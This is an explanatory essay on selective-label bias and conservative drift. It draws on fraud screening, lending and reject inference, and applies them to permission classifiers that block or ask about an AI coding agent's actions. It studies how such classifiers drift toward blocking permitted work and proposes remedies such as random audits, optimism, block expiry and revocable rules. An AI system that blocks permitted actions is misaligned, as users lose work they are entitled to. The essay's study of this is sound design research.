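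A model trained only on the analysts' labels also chose better alerts than one trained only on the delayed labels. But it was by far the worst at ranking payments in general, most of which are very different from the ones analysts check.

Inverse-probability weighting did not solve this problem, and the weighted model chose worse alerts than the unweighted one. Because the system selects payments for their high risk, the payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to enter the data, so they get the smallest weights. Weighting did correct the bias when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead drew the training payments at random from those above €500.

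Analysts could use some of their checks on payments that look less risky, to find fraud the classifier misses. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, using 12 million payments over 60 days. Using five of the 100 daily checks on random payments made detection worse. At a fraud rate of about 0.2%, 300 random checks (five a day for 60 days) would find fewer than one fraud on average.

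Giving the five checks to payments with scores near 0.5 didn't help either. Only 0.35% of payments with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 61.9% of those above 0.99, so an ask band around 0.5 would have sent analysts almost only genuine payments. The model had learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, so a score of 0.5 meant roughly average risk, not an even chance of fraud.

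These experiments cover payments that the company had already approved, which it can also label by waiting for disputes. A random check is more useful on a blocked payment, because the company has no other way to get a label.

### How blocked payments affect the next model

Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 payments in which the card and the shopper's internet address come from different countries. Of these, 600 are fraudulent and 400 are genuine. The classifier approves another 1,000 payments with the same mismatch because they look safe in other ways, and 20 of those turn out to be fraudulent. The company has to decide how to record the blocked payments before it trains the next model.

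| Treatment of the 1,000 blocked payments | Recorded frauds among payments with a mismatch | Recorded fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, if the company knew them | 620 of 2,000 | 31% |
| Left out | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| All labelled as fraud | 1,020 of 2,000 | 51% |

If the company leaves these payments out, a mismatch looks almost harmless, so the next model may start approving payments with a mismatch. If it labels them all as fraud, 400 false labels make a mismatch look worse than it is, and the next model may block some payments that the first one approved. The same decisions can therefore make the next model more lenient or stricter, depending on how the company records them.

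As in lending, only the lenient mistake gets corrected, because a later model learns from chargebacks to block the frauds again. A company that always leaves out blocked payments might therefore alternate between strict and lenient models. If the payments are worth $50 each, every 1,000 that a lenient model stops blocking cost the company $30,000 in fraud.

Manapat describes what can happen when a company leaves blocked payments out of its training data. A second model, built the same way as the first but a year later and from newer data, performed much worse in both testing and production. The first model had been blocking frauds that the second needed to learn from. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat doesn't think this could explain such a large drop. The talk gives no error rates for the second model, so it's unclear whether the model was too lenient, too strict or less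 accurate overall.

### When every block counts as fraud

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that labelling blocked cases as fraud is common practice. They simulated its effects using more than 500,000 real applications to open an account at a large bank. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. They trained a model on three months of applications, labelled everything it blocked as fraud, moved forward a month and trained another. In each of four rounds, they set the threshold so that the model appeared to block 5% of genuine applicants, the most banks usually accept.

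The true rate was much higher. For the group labelled "Old", it rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. For the group labelled "Young", the paper gives 15% for both rounds but describes a threefold increase, so the first-round figure is probably a misprint.

The rise was fast because fraud is rare. Of 10,000 applications, about 100 are fraudulent and 9,900 are genuine. A model that blocks 5% of the genuine ones adds 495 false fraud labels to the 100 true ones, so 83% of the applications labelled as fraud in the next training set are genuine.

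Resetting the threshold makes this worse, as it did in the hospital simulation. If the models keep ranking applicants in the same order, the true rate rises from 5% to 9.8%, 14.3% and then 18.5%, while the bank sees 5% every time.

Pombal and colleagues also tried discarding older data. This seemed to narrow the gap between the apparent and true rates, but it widened the difference between the two groups. Discarding older data was one of the worst methods in the hospital simulation, so it is not reliable.

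Giving each group its own threshold didn't solve the problem either. The thresholds equalised the groups' false-positive rates in the mislabelled data, but the true rates still tended to move apart as the false labels accumulated. A bank could therefore believe it was treating both groups equally while wrongly blocking far more people in one of them.

A second study of the same kind of data tested how false labels affect groups. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, randomly assigned applications to two invented groups, A and B, and then changed some of group A's training labels:

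| True fraud rates | Change to group A's labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Some genuine applications become frauds, until A's recorded rate is double B's | More false blocks in group A |
| A's is double B's | Some frauds become genuine applications, until the recorded rates are equal | Roughly equal error rates |

Very few false labels caused the harm in the first row. When about 1% of applications are fraudulent, labelling one in every hundred genuine applications as fraud is enough to double the recorded fraud rate. A model that blocks 5% of a group's genuine applicants and records them as frauds creates false labels at five times that rate within the group.

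The second row is not a good reason to use false labels to achieve fairness. Erasing real frauds from the records also removes examples the model needs, and a bank could erase the right number only if it already knew the true fraud rates.

### Reject inference

Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. Credit scorers usually respond with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved and adds those estimates to the training data. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to payment fraud in online shopping.

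The simplest version takes the estimates from the lender's existing model, so it can't add any information. Suppose a logistic regression gives a refused applicant a 40% chance of repaying. The lender adds this person to the data as 0.4 of a repayment and 0.6 of a default, then refits the model. The weights don't change, because every added case matches the existing model's prediction.

If the lender instead rounds each estimate to the more likely outcome, everyone with a 40% chance of repaying is labelled a defaulter. The refitted model will then refuse such applicants with more confidence, although the lender has learned nothing new about them. This is the same mistake as labelling all 1,000 blocked payments as fraud.

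To do better, a lender needs outside evidence, such as whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, or an assumption about how refused applicants differ from accepted ones. It might assume that refused applicants default 1.5 times as often as accepted applicants with the same file. If 30% of the accepted applicants default, it would then estimate a default rate of 45% for the refused ones. This assumption improves the model if the loan officer had good reasons for the refusals that were not in the file. Otherwise it makes the model too strict, and the lender can't tell from its own records which is the case.

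Fraud detection offers some evidence about when filling in missing labels works. Carcillo and colleagues labelled 1,000 random unchecked payments a day as genuine. This improved the precision of the top 100 alerts by about 6%, because the analysts' labels covered so few ordinary payments. The added labels were correct for about 998 payments in 1,000, whereas labelling all the blocked payments in the earlier example as fraud would be correct for only 600 in 1,000.

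A lender can also estimate a range of plausible repayment chances for each refused applicant instead of making a single guess. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training the model against the worst case within that range. They prove a limit on how far each model update can be from the one the lender would make if it knew every outcome. The limit is tighter when the lender refuses fewer people or can specify narrower ranges. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as training on every applicant's true outcome.

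The proof requires the true chance of repayment to lie within the range. A range from 0% to 100% always satisfies this but gives the weakest guarantee. If a lender chooses a narrow range because its old model made confident predictions, the guarantee depends on those predictions being right.

### Releasing some payments at random

A payment company can approve a few of the payments it would normally block, rather than guess whether they are fraudulent. In the basic version Manapat describes, the company approves a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute.

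Of the 1,000 blocked payments in the earlier example, it would release 50, of which about 30 would be fraudulent. Each released payment had a one-in-twenty chance of selection, so it counts as 20 payments. The 30 frauds therefore count as 600 and the 20 genuine payments as 400. Adding these weighted payments to the approved ones brings the recorded fraud rate for mismatched payments back to 31%.

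At $50 a payment, the 30 frauds cost about $1,500. The shop normally bears this cost through chargebacks, though the payment company may cover it. In return, 20 genuine customers complete purchases that the classifier would have blocked.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 released payments. The true number of frauds could plausibly be from about 460 to 740, which leaves 260 to 540 false blocks. Halving this uncertainty would take four times as many released payments and cost about $6,000. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month for deliberate losses. At the same fraud rate and price, that would pay for about 333 releases, enough to estimate the share of false blocks to within roughly five percentage points.

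A company can spend this budget more carefully by releasing more payments near the threshold and fewer with very high scores. Suppose 500 of the blocked payments are near the threshold and 40% of them are fraudulent, while the other 500 have high scores and 80% are fraudulent. The company releases 8% of the first group and 2% of the second:

| Group | Released | Expected frauds | Weight | Estimated frauds |
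|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 40 | 16 | 12.5 | 200 |
| High scores | 10 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 24 | | 600 |

The expected loss falls from $1,500 to $1,200, and the company gets 40 labels near the threshold instead of about 25. But each of the ten high-scoring payments now counts as 50, so one unexpected result among them changes the estimate a lot. Stripe's first attempt to track its classifier over a rolling 90-day period ran into this problem. If a company releases only one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000, and the measured error rates jump when that payment enters or leaves the 90-day period.

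The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, which often isn't true of fraud. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole checkout session rather than each attempt separately.

The company can reuse these labels to test any number of new models and thresholds. For example, if it now blocks payments that score above 50 and is considering a threshold of 62, it can add up the weights of the released payments that score between 50 and 62 and see how many were fraudulent. Without releases, it could find out only by raising the threshold for real customers.

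### How companies use the method

The payment company Adyen calls its version "control traffic". According to its *Control traffic* (2021), Adyen lets a very small random share of payments through regardless of the risk assessment. Shops can look up these payments to see which of their own rules would have blocked a good customer. Adyen calls the practice an industry standard.

Adyen excludes from its control traffic payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries, payments that have failed several times in a row and anything on a shop's block or trust list. This limits losses, but the sample can't represent the excluded payments. If a shop wrongly puts an honest customer on its block list, control traffic will never reveal the mistake. Meta's image banks had a similar weakness, although Meta's users could appeal.

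The travel site Booking.com takes its random sample from all traffic, not only from the cases it would block. Krutikov, Kiriukhin and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Tabular Transformers for Fraud Detection*, explain that the company can't reliably recover the true labels of actions it has blocked, and guessing them could add more bias. Labelling the random sample is expensive, so the sample is small, and companies often train only on such a sample and ignore the rest of their data.

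Krutikov and colleagues first trained a neural network on tens of millions of events from outside the random sample. One of their methods needed no fraud labels at this stage, because the network learned general patterns by reconstructing missing or altered details. They then trained the network to recognise fraud using only the random sample. It performed considerably better than the decision-tree models that such companies normally use, and it needed fewer labels to match them. Because the final training on fraud used only the representative sample, bias in which events the company had labelled could distort the model less.

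A company can also test one rule at a time. Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) describes experiments with 3-D Secure, an extra check in which a bank may ask the cardholder to confirm a payment. Deliveroo exempted some users from a rule that triggered the check and compared them with users still subject to it. This measures the rule's effects, including any sales it prevents, but each experiment compares only two policies.

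### Evidence from live systems

Neither Manapat's talk nor Adyen's page gives a real rate of false blocks, and the numbers in Manapat's examples are invented. A company can't calculate the rate from its own records unless it randomly lets through some of the payments it would otherwise block. Even a company that tests its classifier on correctly labelled payments can get a misleading figure if the test set contains too many frauds.

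*SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a fraud detector based on a language model on 16,140 payments from nine weeks of real traffic. The test set includes every confirmed fraud but only some of the genuine payments, which raises the fraud rate to 5%. In ordinary traffic, fraud affects about one payment in 1,000, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of frauds and blocks 1% of genuine payments. About 76% of its blocks would be correct in a test set with 5% fraud, but only about 6% would be correct in ordinary traffic.

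The *SR-Fraud* test replays old payments to measure how well the system detects fraud, but it doesn't measure whether repeated retraining makes the system stricter. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* does measure growing strictness, with a rise from 8% to 30%, but in a simulation. Stripe's disappointing second model came from a live system, but Manapat doesn't report how many genuine payments it blocked.

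Drift would also be hard to recognise in a live system because the amount of fraud changes quickly. In the *SR-Fraud* data, the weekly number of frauds ranged from 38 to 90 in the first seven weeks, rose to 235 in the eighth and fell to 103 in the ninth. A classifier that blocked more than twice as many payments in the eighth week might have been responding correctly. If its designers then labelled all those blocks as fraud, the next model could stay just as strict after the attack ended.

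## Detecting and correcting the drift

A rising block rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a classifier has drifted. The cause may be an increase in fraud, or a policy that rightly becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, like the one in Wei (2021), *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*. To show conservative drift, a company has to rule out changes in the cases, users' preferences and its own policy.

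### Replaying the same cases

Developers can test for drift by running every version of the classifier on the same set of labelled cases. Any difference between versions then comes from the classifier, or from chance if the classifier is a language model that gives different verdicts on the same case. To account for chance, developers should run each case several times.

Suppose a replay set holds 2,000 actions. Users read each one carefully, approved 1,800 and refused 200. The January version of the classifier blocks nine of the approved actions and runs 20 of the refused ones. By June, the block rate in daily use has risen from 1% to 3%. The June version's results on the replay set can help explain why:

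| Approved actions blocked | Refused actions run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | The agent now proposes different actions |
| 45 | 20 | The classifier has become stricter without catching more |
| 45 | 5 | The classifier has become stricter and catches more, perhaps because its developers moved a threshold |

Only the middle row clearly shows drift. For the bottom row, the developers need to check whether anyone chose the change. They should also count how often each version asks questions, since drift can include asking more often.

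A replay set built only from deferred cases would, like the log, contain almost none of the routine actions that a drifting classifier might start to block, so the company has to collect some labels from outside the ask band. It also has to keep the replay set out of the training data, or the classifier may do well on these 2,000 actions and badly on others like them.

The labels also go out of date, so detecting the drift requires new answers from users. If users have become more permissive since January, a classifier that still matches their January answers will pass the test while blocking actions they would now approve.

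### Auditing a random sample of blocks

In an audit, the system picks blocked actions at random and asks the user whether they would have approved them. The number of answers it needs depends on the precision the company wants. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

If users would have approved 70% of the blocked actions, an estimate to within 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many. For a company whose classifier blocks 400 actions a week, the audit would take this long:

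| Share of blocks audited | Answers a week | Weeks to get within 10 points | Weeks to get within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 20 | 81 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 1 | 4 |

At 1%, a company that started its audit in January would have its first usable estimate in late May. Detecting a change takes longer, because it requires two estimates. If each has a margin of error of 10 points, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 14.

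A single developer produces far fewer blocks. If the agent has ten actions blocked a week, auditing 5% of them would take more than three years to produce 81 answers. Asking about every block would take eight weeks, but the classifier would then never block an action without asking. A company can instead pool its users' answers, which will reveal a general drift but not a classifier that has become too strict for one person.

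An audit can correct a mistaken block long before it produces a precise estimate. In the package example, a 5% audit would reopen a mistaken block after about 29 requests on average.

### When some answers are missing

Some users will ignore the audit question, and they may differ from the users who answer. The company can still calculate a range by first assuming that everyone who didn't answer would have refused, then assuming that they would all have approved. Suppose it audits 100 blocks in January and another 100 in June:

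| | Would have approved | Would have refused | No answer | Share of false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 70 | 10 | 20–30% |
| June | 56 | 24 | 20 | 56–76% |

Of the users who answered in June, 70% would have approved, though the true share in the sample could be between 56% and 76%, depending on the missing answers. The two ranges don't overlap, so the share of false blocks rose in the sample, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. But the classifier may not have changed, because the share would also rise if the agent had stopped proposing objectionable actions. The replay set can distinguish these explanations.

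Bounds on the approval rate are much less useful without an audit. In the earlier log of 10,000 actions, the system ran 9,000 without asking, and users approved 600 of the other 1,000. The true approval rate could be anything from 6% to 96%.

Even a wide range can be enough to decide between blocking and asking. In the package example, a false block has a loss of 1 and a question has a loss of 0.3. Blocking the 100 actions in the June audit therefore led to a total loss between 56 and 76, while asking about all of them would have led to a loss of 30. Asking would have been better whatever the missing answers were. In January, the loss from blocking was between 20 and 30, so blocking was no worse than asking.

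Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to the harder problem of making an algorithm both accurate and fair to two groups. They measure fairness by how similar the groups' rates of favourable decisions are. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing labels could justify the current algorithm. If none could, it constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

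### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

When several people make the same kind of decision, one may block a case that another would have allowed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences to compare a model with human deciders without guessing any missing outcomes.

Suppose a bank assigns payments to its analysts at random. Analyst A approves 90 out of 100, of which nine turn out to be fraudulent. Analyst B is stricter and approves 80 out of 100, of which six are fraudulent. The bank wants to know whether a model that also approves 80 would do better than B:

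1. Take the 90 payments that A approved, since the bank knows how they turned out.
2. Rank them by the model's estimate of risk.
3. Remove the ten riskiest, which leaves 80.
4. Count the frauds among those 80.

If four are left, the model does better than B at the same strictness. Five of the ten removed payments were fraudulent, so the other five were genuine payments that the model would have blocked.

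The method needs random assignment and a lenient decider with plenty of cases. It also assumes that the model would have blocked the ten payments that A blocked. Its main limitation for detecting drift is that it can't test anything more lenient than the most lenient decider. If every analyst refuses a certain kind of payment, contraction can't show that they are all wrong.

In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) give a formula for calculating the true rate of good cases from such differences. For two deciders, it amounts to dividing the number of extra good cases the lenient one approves by the total number of extra cases that person approves. A approved ten more payments than B and seven more genuine ones (81 compared with 74), so the formula gives 70%.

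That can't be right, because 81 of A's 100 payments were certainly genuine. The formula works only if the payments that A approves and B doesn't are, on average, as likely to be genuine as all the others, but here they are the doubtful ones. Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumption too strong for many applications and derive bounds for when it fails. In this example, anywhere from none to all of the ten payments that A blocked could be genuine, so the true rate is between 81% and 91%.

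A coding agent that serves one developer has no second person to make the deferred decisions. But a company could randomly assign users to a stricter or a more lenient version of the classifier and compare what happens to similar actions under each version.

### Training on the audit answers

Developers can also use audit answers to correct the next version of the classifier, through inverse-probability weighting. The method failed on the log of 10,000 actions because 9,000 of them had no chance of producing an answer. Suppose the system now asks about a random 1% of those 9,000, or 90 actions. Users would approve 99% of the 9,000, so about 89 of the 90 answers would be approvals.

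| | Approvals in the log | Weight | Estimated approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked because the score was doubtful | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Asked at random | 89 | 100 | 8,900 |
| Total | 689 | | 9,500 |

The estimated approval rate is 95%, close to the true rate of 95.1% and far from the 60% in the original log. This estimate requires 90 extra questions, and one more refusal among them would lower the estimate by a full percentage point.

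Liu and colleagues use the same weighting. The method requires that every kind of case have some chance of being labelled and that this chance depend only on recorded features. A random audit meets both conditions because the company sets the chances itself, but old records of human decisions often fail to meet both. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that several existing correction methods nevertheless assume that nothing unrecorded influenced the decisions.

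Weighting doesn't correct careless answers. If the tired user in the package example answered the audit, 94% instead of 70% of the blocked installations would look like false blocks, and a classifier trained on the answers would become too lenient. A company could estimate how carefully people read by including a few commands with known answers, as Anthropic did with its hired testers, as long as approving them doesn't run anything.

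### What an answer costs

A fraud screen usually has to let a payment through to learn whether it was genuine, as Stripe does with a few payments it would otherwise block. At the price and fraud rate in the earlier example, releasing 81 payments would cost about $2,430. The company would also have to wait weeks for the disputes, and a lender may wait years to learn the outcome of a loan.

A permission system can get answers by prompting its users. Nobody can properly read an unfamiliar command in the two seconds that Shukla and colleagues give for a needless check-in. At 30 seconds each, 81 answers would take about 40 minutes, compared with less than three minutes at their rate. Even 40 minutes is a small burden, especially if the company spreads the questions over many users.

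The more serious drawback is approval fatigue, which depends mostly on which decisions the company audits. At roughly the proportions in Kiro's week of internal use, a classifier that blocks 400 actions would ask users about 800 and allow 38,800. Auditing 5% of the blocks would add 20 questions to those 800, which users would hardly notice. Auditing 1% of the allowed actions would add 388, an increase of almost half. A company worried about conservative drift can therefore audit blocks often. It can audit allowed actions less often, or show them to users in a summary afterwards.

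The wording of the question matters too. Asking "Would you have approved this?" is safe because the command doesn't run whatever the user answers. But people may answer differently when nothing is at stake. In Wijesekera and colleagues' phone studies, they refused far more often when their answers had no effect, so a hypothetical audit could miss some false blocks. Asking whether to run the command now avoids this problem, but a careless yes could do damage.

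Where learning does require letting bad cases through, a company can limit how many it accepts at a time. Some earlier methods accept everybody at first and learn from the results. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, object that no bank would tolerate the resulting losses in its first years. Their method identifies applicants who resemble few of the people whose outcomes the bank already knows. In every round, it accepts some of these applicants while capping the expected share of defaulters among everyone accepted.

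Suppose the cap is 10%, and the bank accepts 1,000 familiar applicants, of whom 5% will default. It can then accept 55 unfamiliar applicants even if all of them default, because 105 defaults among 1,055 loans is just under 10%. In tests on two public datasets, about income and credit, Keswani and colleagues found that the method accepted more of the good applicants in every group, with only a small loss in overall performance. Their guarantees hold only if the bank's original policy already meets the cap.

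### Giving uncertain cases the benefit of the doubt

Random audits are as likely to check a block based on two answers as one based on two hundred, whereas optimistic methods concentrate on the blocks with little evidence behind them.

*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a lender can test some of its model's refusals by adding pretend repayments to the data. The lender first trains a model on the real outcomes. It then randomly selects some of the applicants the model would refuse, adds them to a copy of the data as though they had repaid, and trains a second model on the copy. If the second model would accept one of these applicants, the lender makes the loan and records whether they repay. It then discards the pretend repayments.

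A single pretend label can change the decision only if there are few real labels for similar cases. In the package example, the classifier would add one pretend approval whenever it was about to block an action:

| Denials so far, with no approvals | Estimate | Estimate with one pretend approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.25 | 0.40 | ask |
| Three | 0.20 | 0.33 | ask |
| Four | 0.17 | 0.29 | block |

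The classifier now blocks package installations only if the user denies the first four, instead of the first two. If the user approves 70% of installations, the chance of a permanent block falls from about 10% to under 1%. But the user has to answer two more questions about each kind of action they always refuse.

Optimism can lead to bad loans, but the defaults enter the data and soon outweigh the pretend repayments. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the method in which the weight of the pretend label also grows over time, so a block based on little evidence should eventually be lifted. If every applicant's chance of repaying is clearly above or clearly below 50%, the total loss from mistakes grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of time.

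They tested a simpler version, with a fixed weight, on three public datasets that they turned into accept-or-reject problems. It did about as well as the best competing methods on two and better on the third, which involved recognising handwritten fives. The optimistic model was three to five times as likely to overrule the first model's rejection of a good case as its rejection of a bad one, so the method did more than accept rejected cases at random.

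Jiang and colleagues add an allowance for uncertainty directly to the score. Their learner accepts a case with features *x* if

estimate + *ρ* √(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*) > cut-off

The matrix *A* summarises the features of all cases with known outcomes, and *ρ* controls how optimistic the learner is. The square root is large when few of those cases resemble *x*. If each kind of action has its own feature, the square root equals one divided by the square root of the number of answers for that kind. With *ρ* at 0.2, the allowance is 0.14 for an estimate based on two answers and 0.014 for one based on 200.

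In simulations on ten public datasets, with two cut-offs and two types of model, this method had the lowest total loss in 33 of the 40 combinations, but the benefit varied a lot. On a bank-marketing dataset with linear regression and the lower cut-off, the loss was 164 with no correction, 118 when the learner accepted some rejected cases at random, and 75 with the uncertainty allowance. With logistic regression on the same data and cut-off, every method had a loss of about 23. A simpler correction, which gave all cases the same allowance and reduced it over time, often did nearly as well, so a company could reasonably start with that.

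These methods work less well when people change their minds. After 200 denials, the allowance is too small to lift a block, even if the user has since started a project where they would approve the action. Optimism can also fail when reviewers have more cases than they can handle, as in Lykouris and Weng's example of text posts that crowd out videos.

### Retraining for the worst case

A company that can't collect many new answers can at least stop the classifier from becoming confident about cases it has never observed. One way is the worst-case training of Valdrighi and colleagues, which needs a range of plausible repayment chances for each refused applicant. They set the range by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying.

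Suppose applicants with a credit score of 600 repay 80% of the time, and every two-point difference in score changes the chance of repayment by at most one percentage point. An applicant with a score of 560 then has between a 60% and a 100% chance of repaying. At 500, the range widens to between 30% and 100%. The ranges narrow as the lender accepts new kinds of applicants, because more of the refused applicants then resemble someone whose outcome is known.

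When the range extends well to both sides of 50%, the safest prediction is close to 50%, because a confident prediction in either direction could be badly wrong. This could help a deferring classifier, because with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, a score near 0.5 leads to a question, and the answer would narrow the range. Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method only in simulated lending, so this benefit is a conjecture.

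The weak point of robust retraining is its assumption about how quickly the chance of repayment can change. A lender can't check this assumption using accepted applicants alone, since repayment might fall sharply just below the cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues gave the method the correct limit on this rate in most of their experiments, and in another they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. Robust retraining therefore reduces the need for random acceptances but doesn't remove it.

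An incorrect limit did little harm in the lending simulation. Setting it 50% too high or too low left the lender's loss unchanged to three decimal places. An incorrect limit may do more harm in a permission system, because commands that look alike can have very different effects. A command to delete a temporary folder may differ by a few characters from one that deletes the user's documents.

### Letting old denials expire

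A system can also let blocks expire on a schedule. If a block expires after a month, the system asks the user about the next similar request, and the user can confirm the block or lift it. Unlike an optimistic method, this also helps when people change their minds, however many times they refused before. Chrome counts only responses from the past 28 days, which has a similar effect.

If the classifier in the package example restarts from scratch when the denials expire, only about one in ten of its mistaken blocks will return. A single expiry therefore reduces the share of action types it wrongly blocks from about 10% to about 1%.

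The drawback is that users have to keep repeating refusals they still mean. Someone with 50 settled refusals would face up to 50 extra questions a month. The system could reduce this by doubling the waiting period each time the user confirms a block. It would then ask about each block after one, three, seven and fifteen months, which is four times instead of fifteen.

Expiry can make a system too lenient if it deletes denials but keeps approvals. Suppose a user has approved seven package installations and denied three. The package classifier's estimate is 8/12, or 0.67, so it asks the user before installing. If it deletes the three denials, the estimate rises to 8/9, or 0.89. After one more approval it reaches 0.90, and the classifier starts installing packages without asking, although the user denied three of the first ten. To avoid this, the system should treat the block as expired but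 keep the old denials as evidence, perhaps with less weight.

Hedwig, the coding agent that learns when to check in, can likewise rely on a developer's early decisions for too long. Because developers' preferences change, Shukla and colleagues suggest that a future version should infer a preference for fewer check-ins from recent decisions, or give those decisions more weight.

### Rules the user can read and revoke

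All of these remedies leave the classifier to infer what the user wants. A user who notices that it has become too strict may prefer to state their preferences directly, which requires a way to see what it has learned.

Hedwig shows the developer its stored preferences and the thresholds they produce. When the developer writes a rule in ordinary language, Hedwig displays its interpretation and saves it only after the developer confirms it. In one demonstration, it turned a ban on writing to a production folder into a hard constraint, which the program enforces regardless of the language model's output. It treated a request to reuse existing code where possible as guidance for the model.

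At the end of each session, Hedwig also reports how many check-ins came from its policy and how many came from the language model's uncertainty. These counts would help a developer find the cause of a rise in check-ins. If only the policy's check-ins have increased, the developer can look at the rules and learned scores. Retraining the classifier won't reduce check-ins that come from the model's uncertainty.

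Hedwig's revoke command withdraws trust the developer has given, so it can only make the agent stricter. A system that blocks actions would also need a command to withdraw a denial. The system should show which actions each denial now affects, since a user who once refused to let an agent delete a database table may not realise that the classifier now applies that refusal to emptying a table as well.

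Rules require users to notice a problem and write a good correction. Many users will probably overcorrect with rules as broad as those common among Claude Code users, which prevent false blocks by removing most of the protection. A narrow rule with an expiry date is safer, but the user has to maintain it.

### Blocks that should stay closed

Some people will object that user decisions should never change certain blocks. If a classifier stops an agent from sending passwords to a stranger, asking the user to audit that block can only do harm, because a tired user might approve the request. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Attackers could also exploit a system that reopens its blocks, since a harmful request that fails today may reach a careless user next week.

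This is a good reason to exclude some actions from the audit, but not to stop auditing. Developers can put the most dangerous actions under fixed rules that no answer can change, as Hedwig does with its hard constraints and Anthropic does with actions its classifier should never approve. If such rules account for 50 of the 400 weekly blocks, the company can still audit the other 350, though the resulting error rate applies only to those.

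Fixed rules can also be wrong, as when Meta kept removing the Colombian police cartoon. They can't correct themselves, so the list should be short, and someone other than the busy user should review it. A security team can later review a random sample of the blocked commands carefully, without running them. If the team finds that a rule mostly stops harmless actions, it can rewrite the rule as an open change to stated policy.
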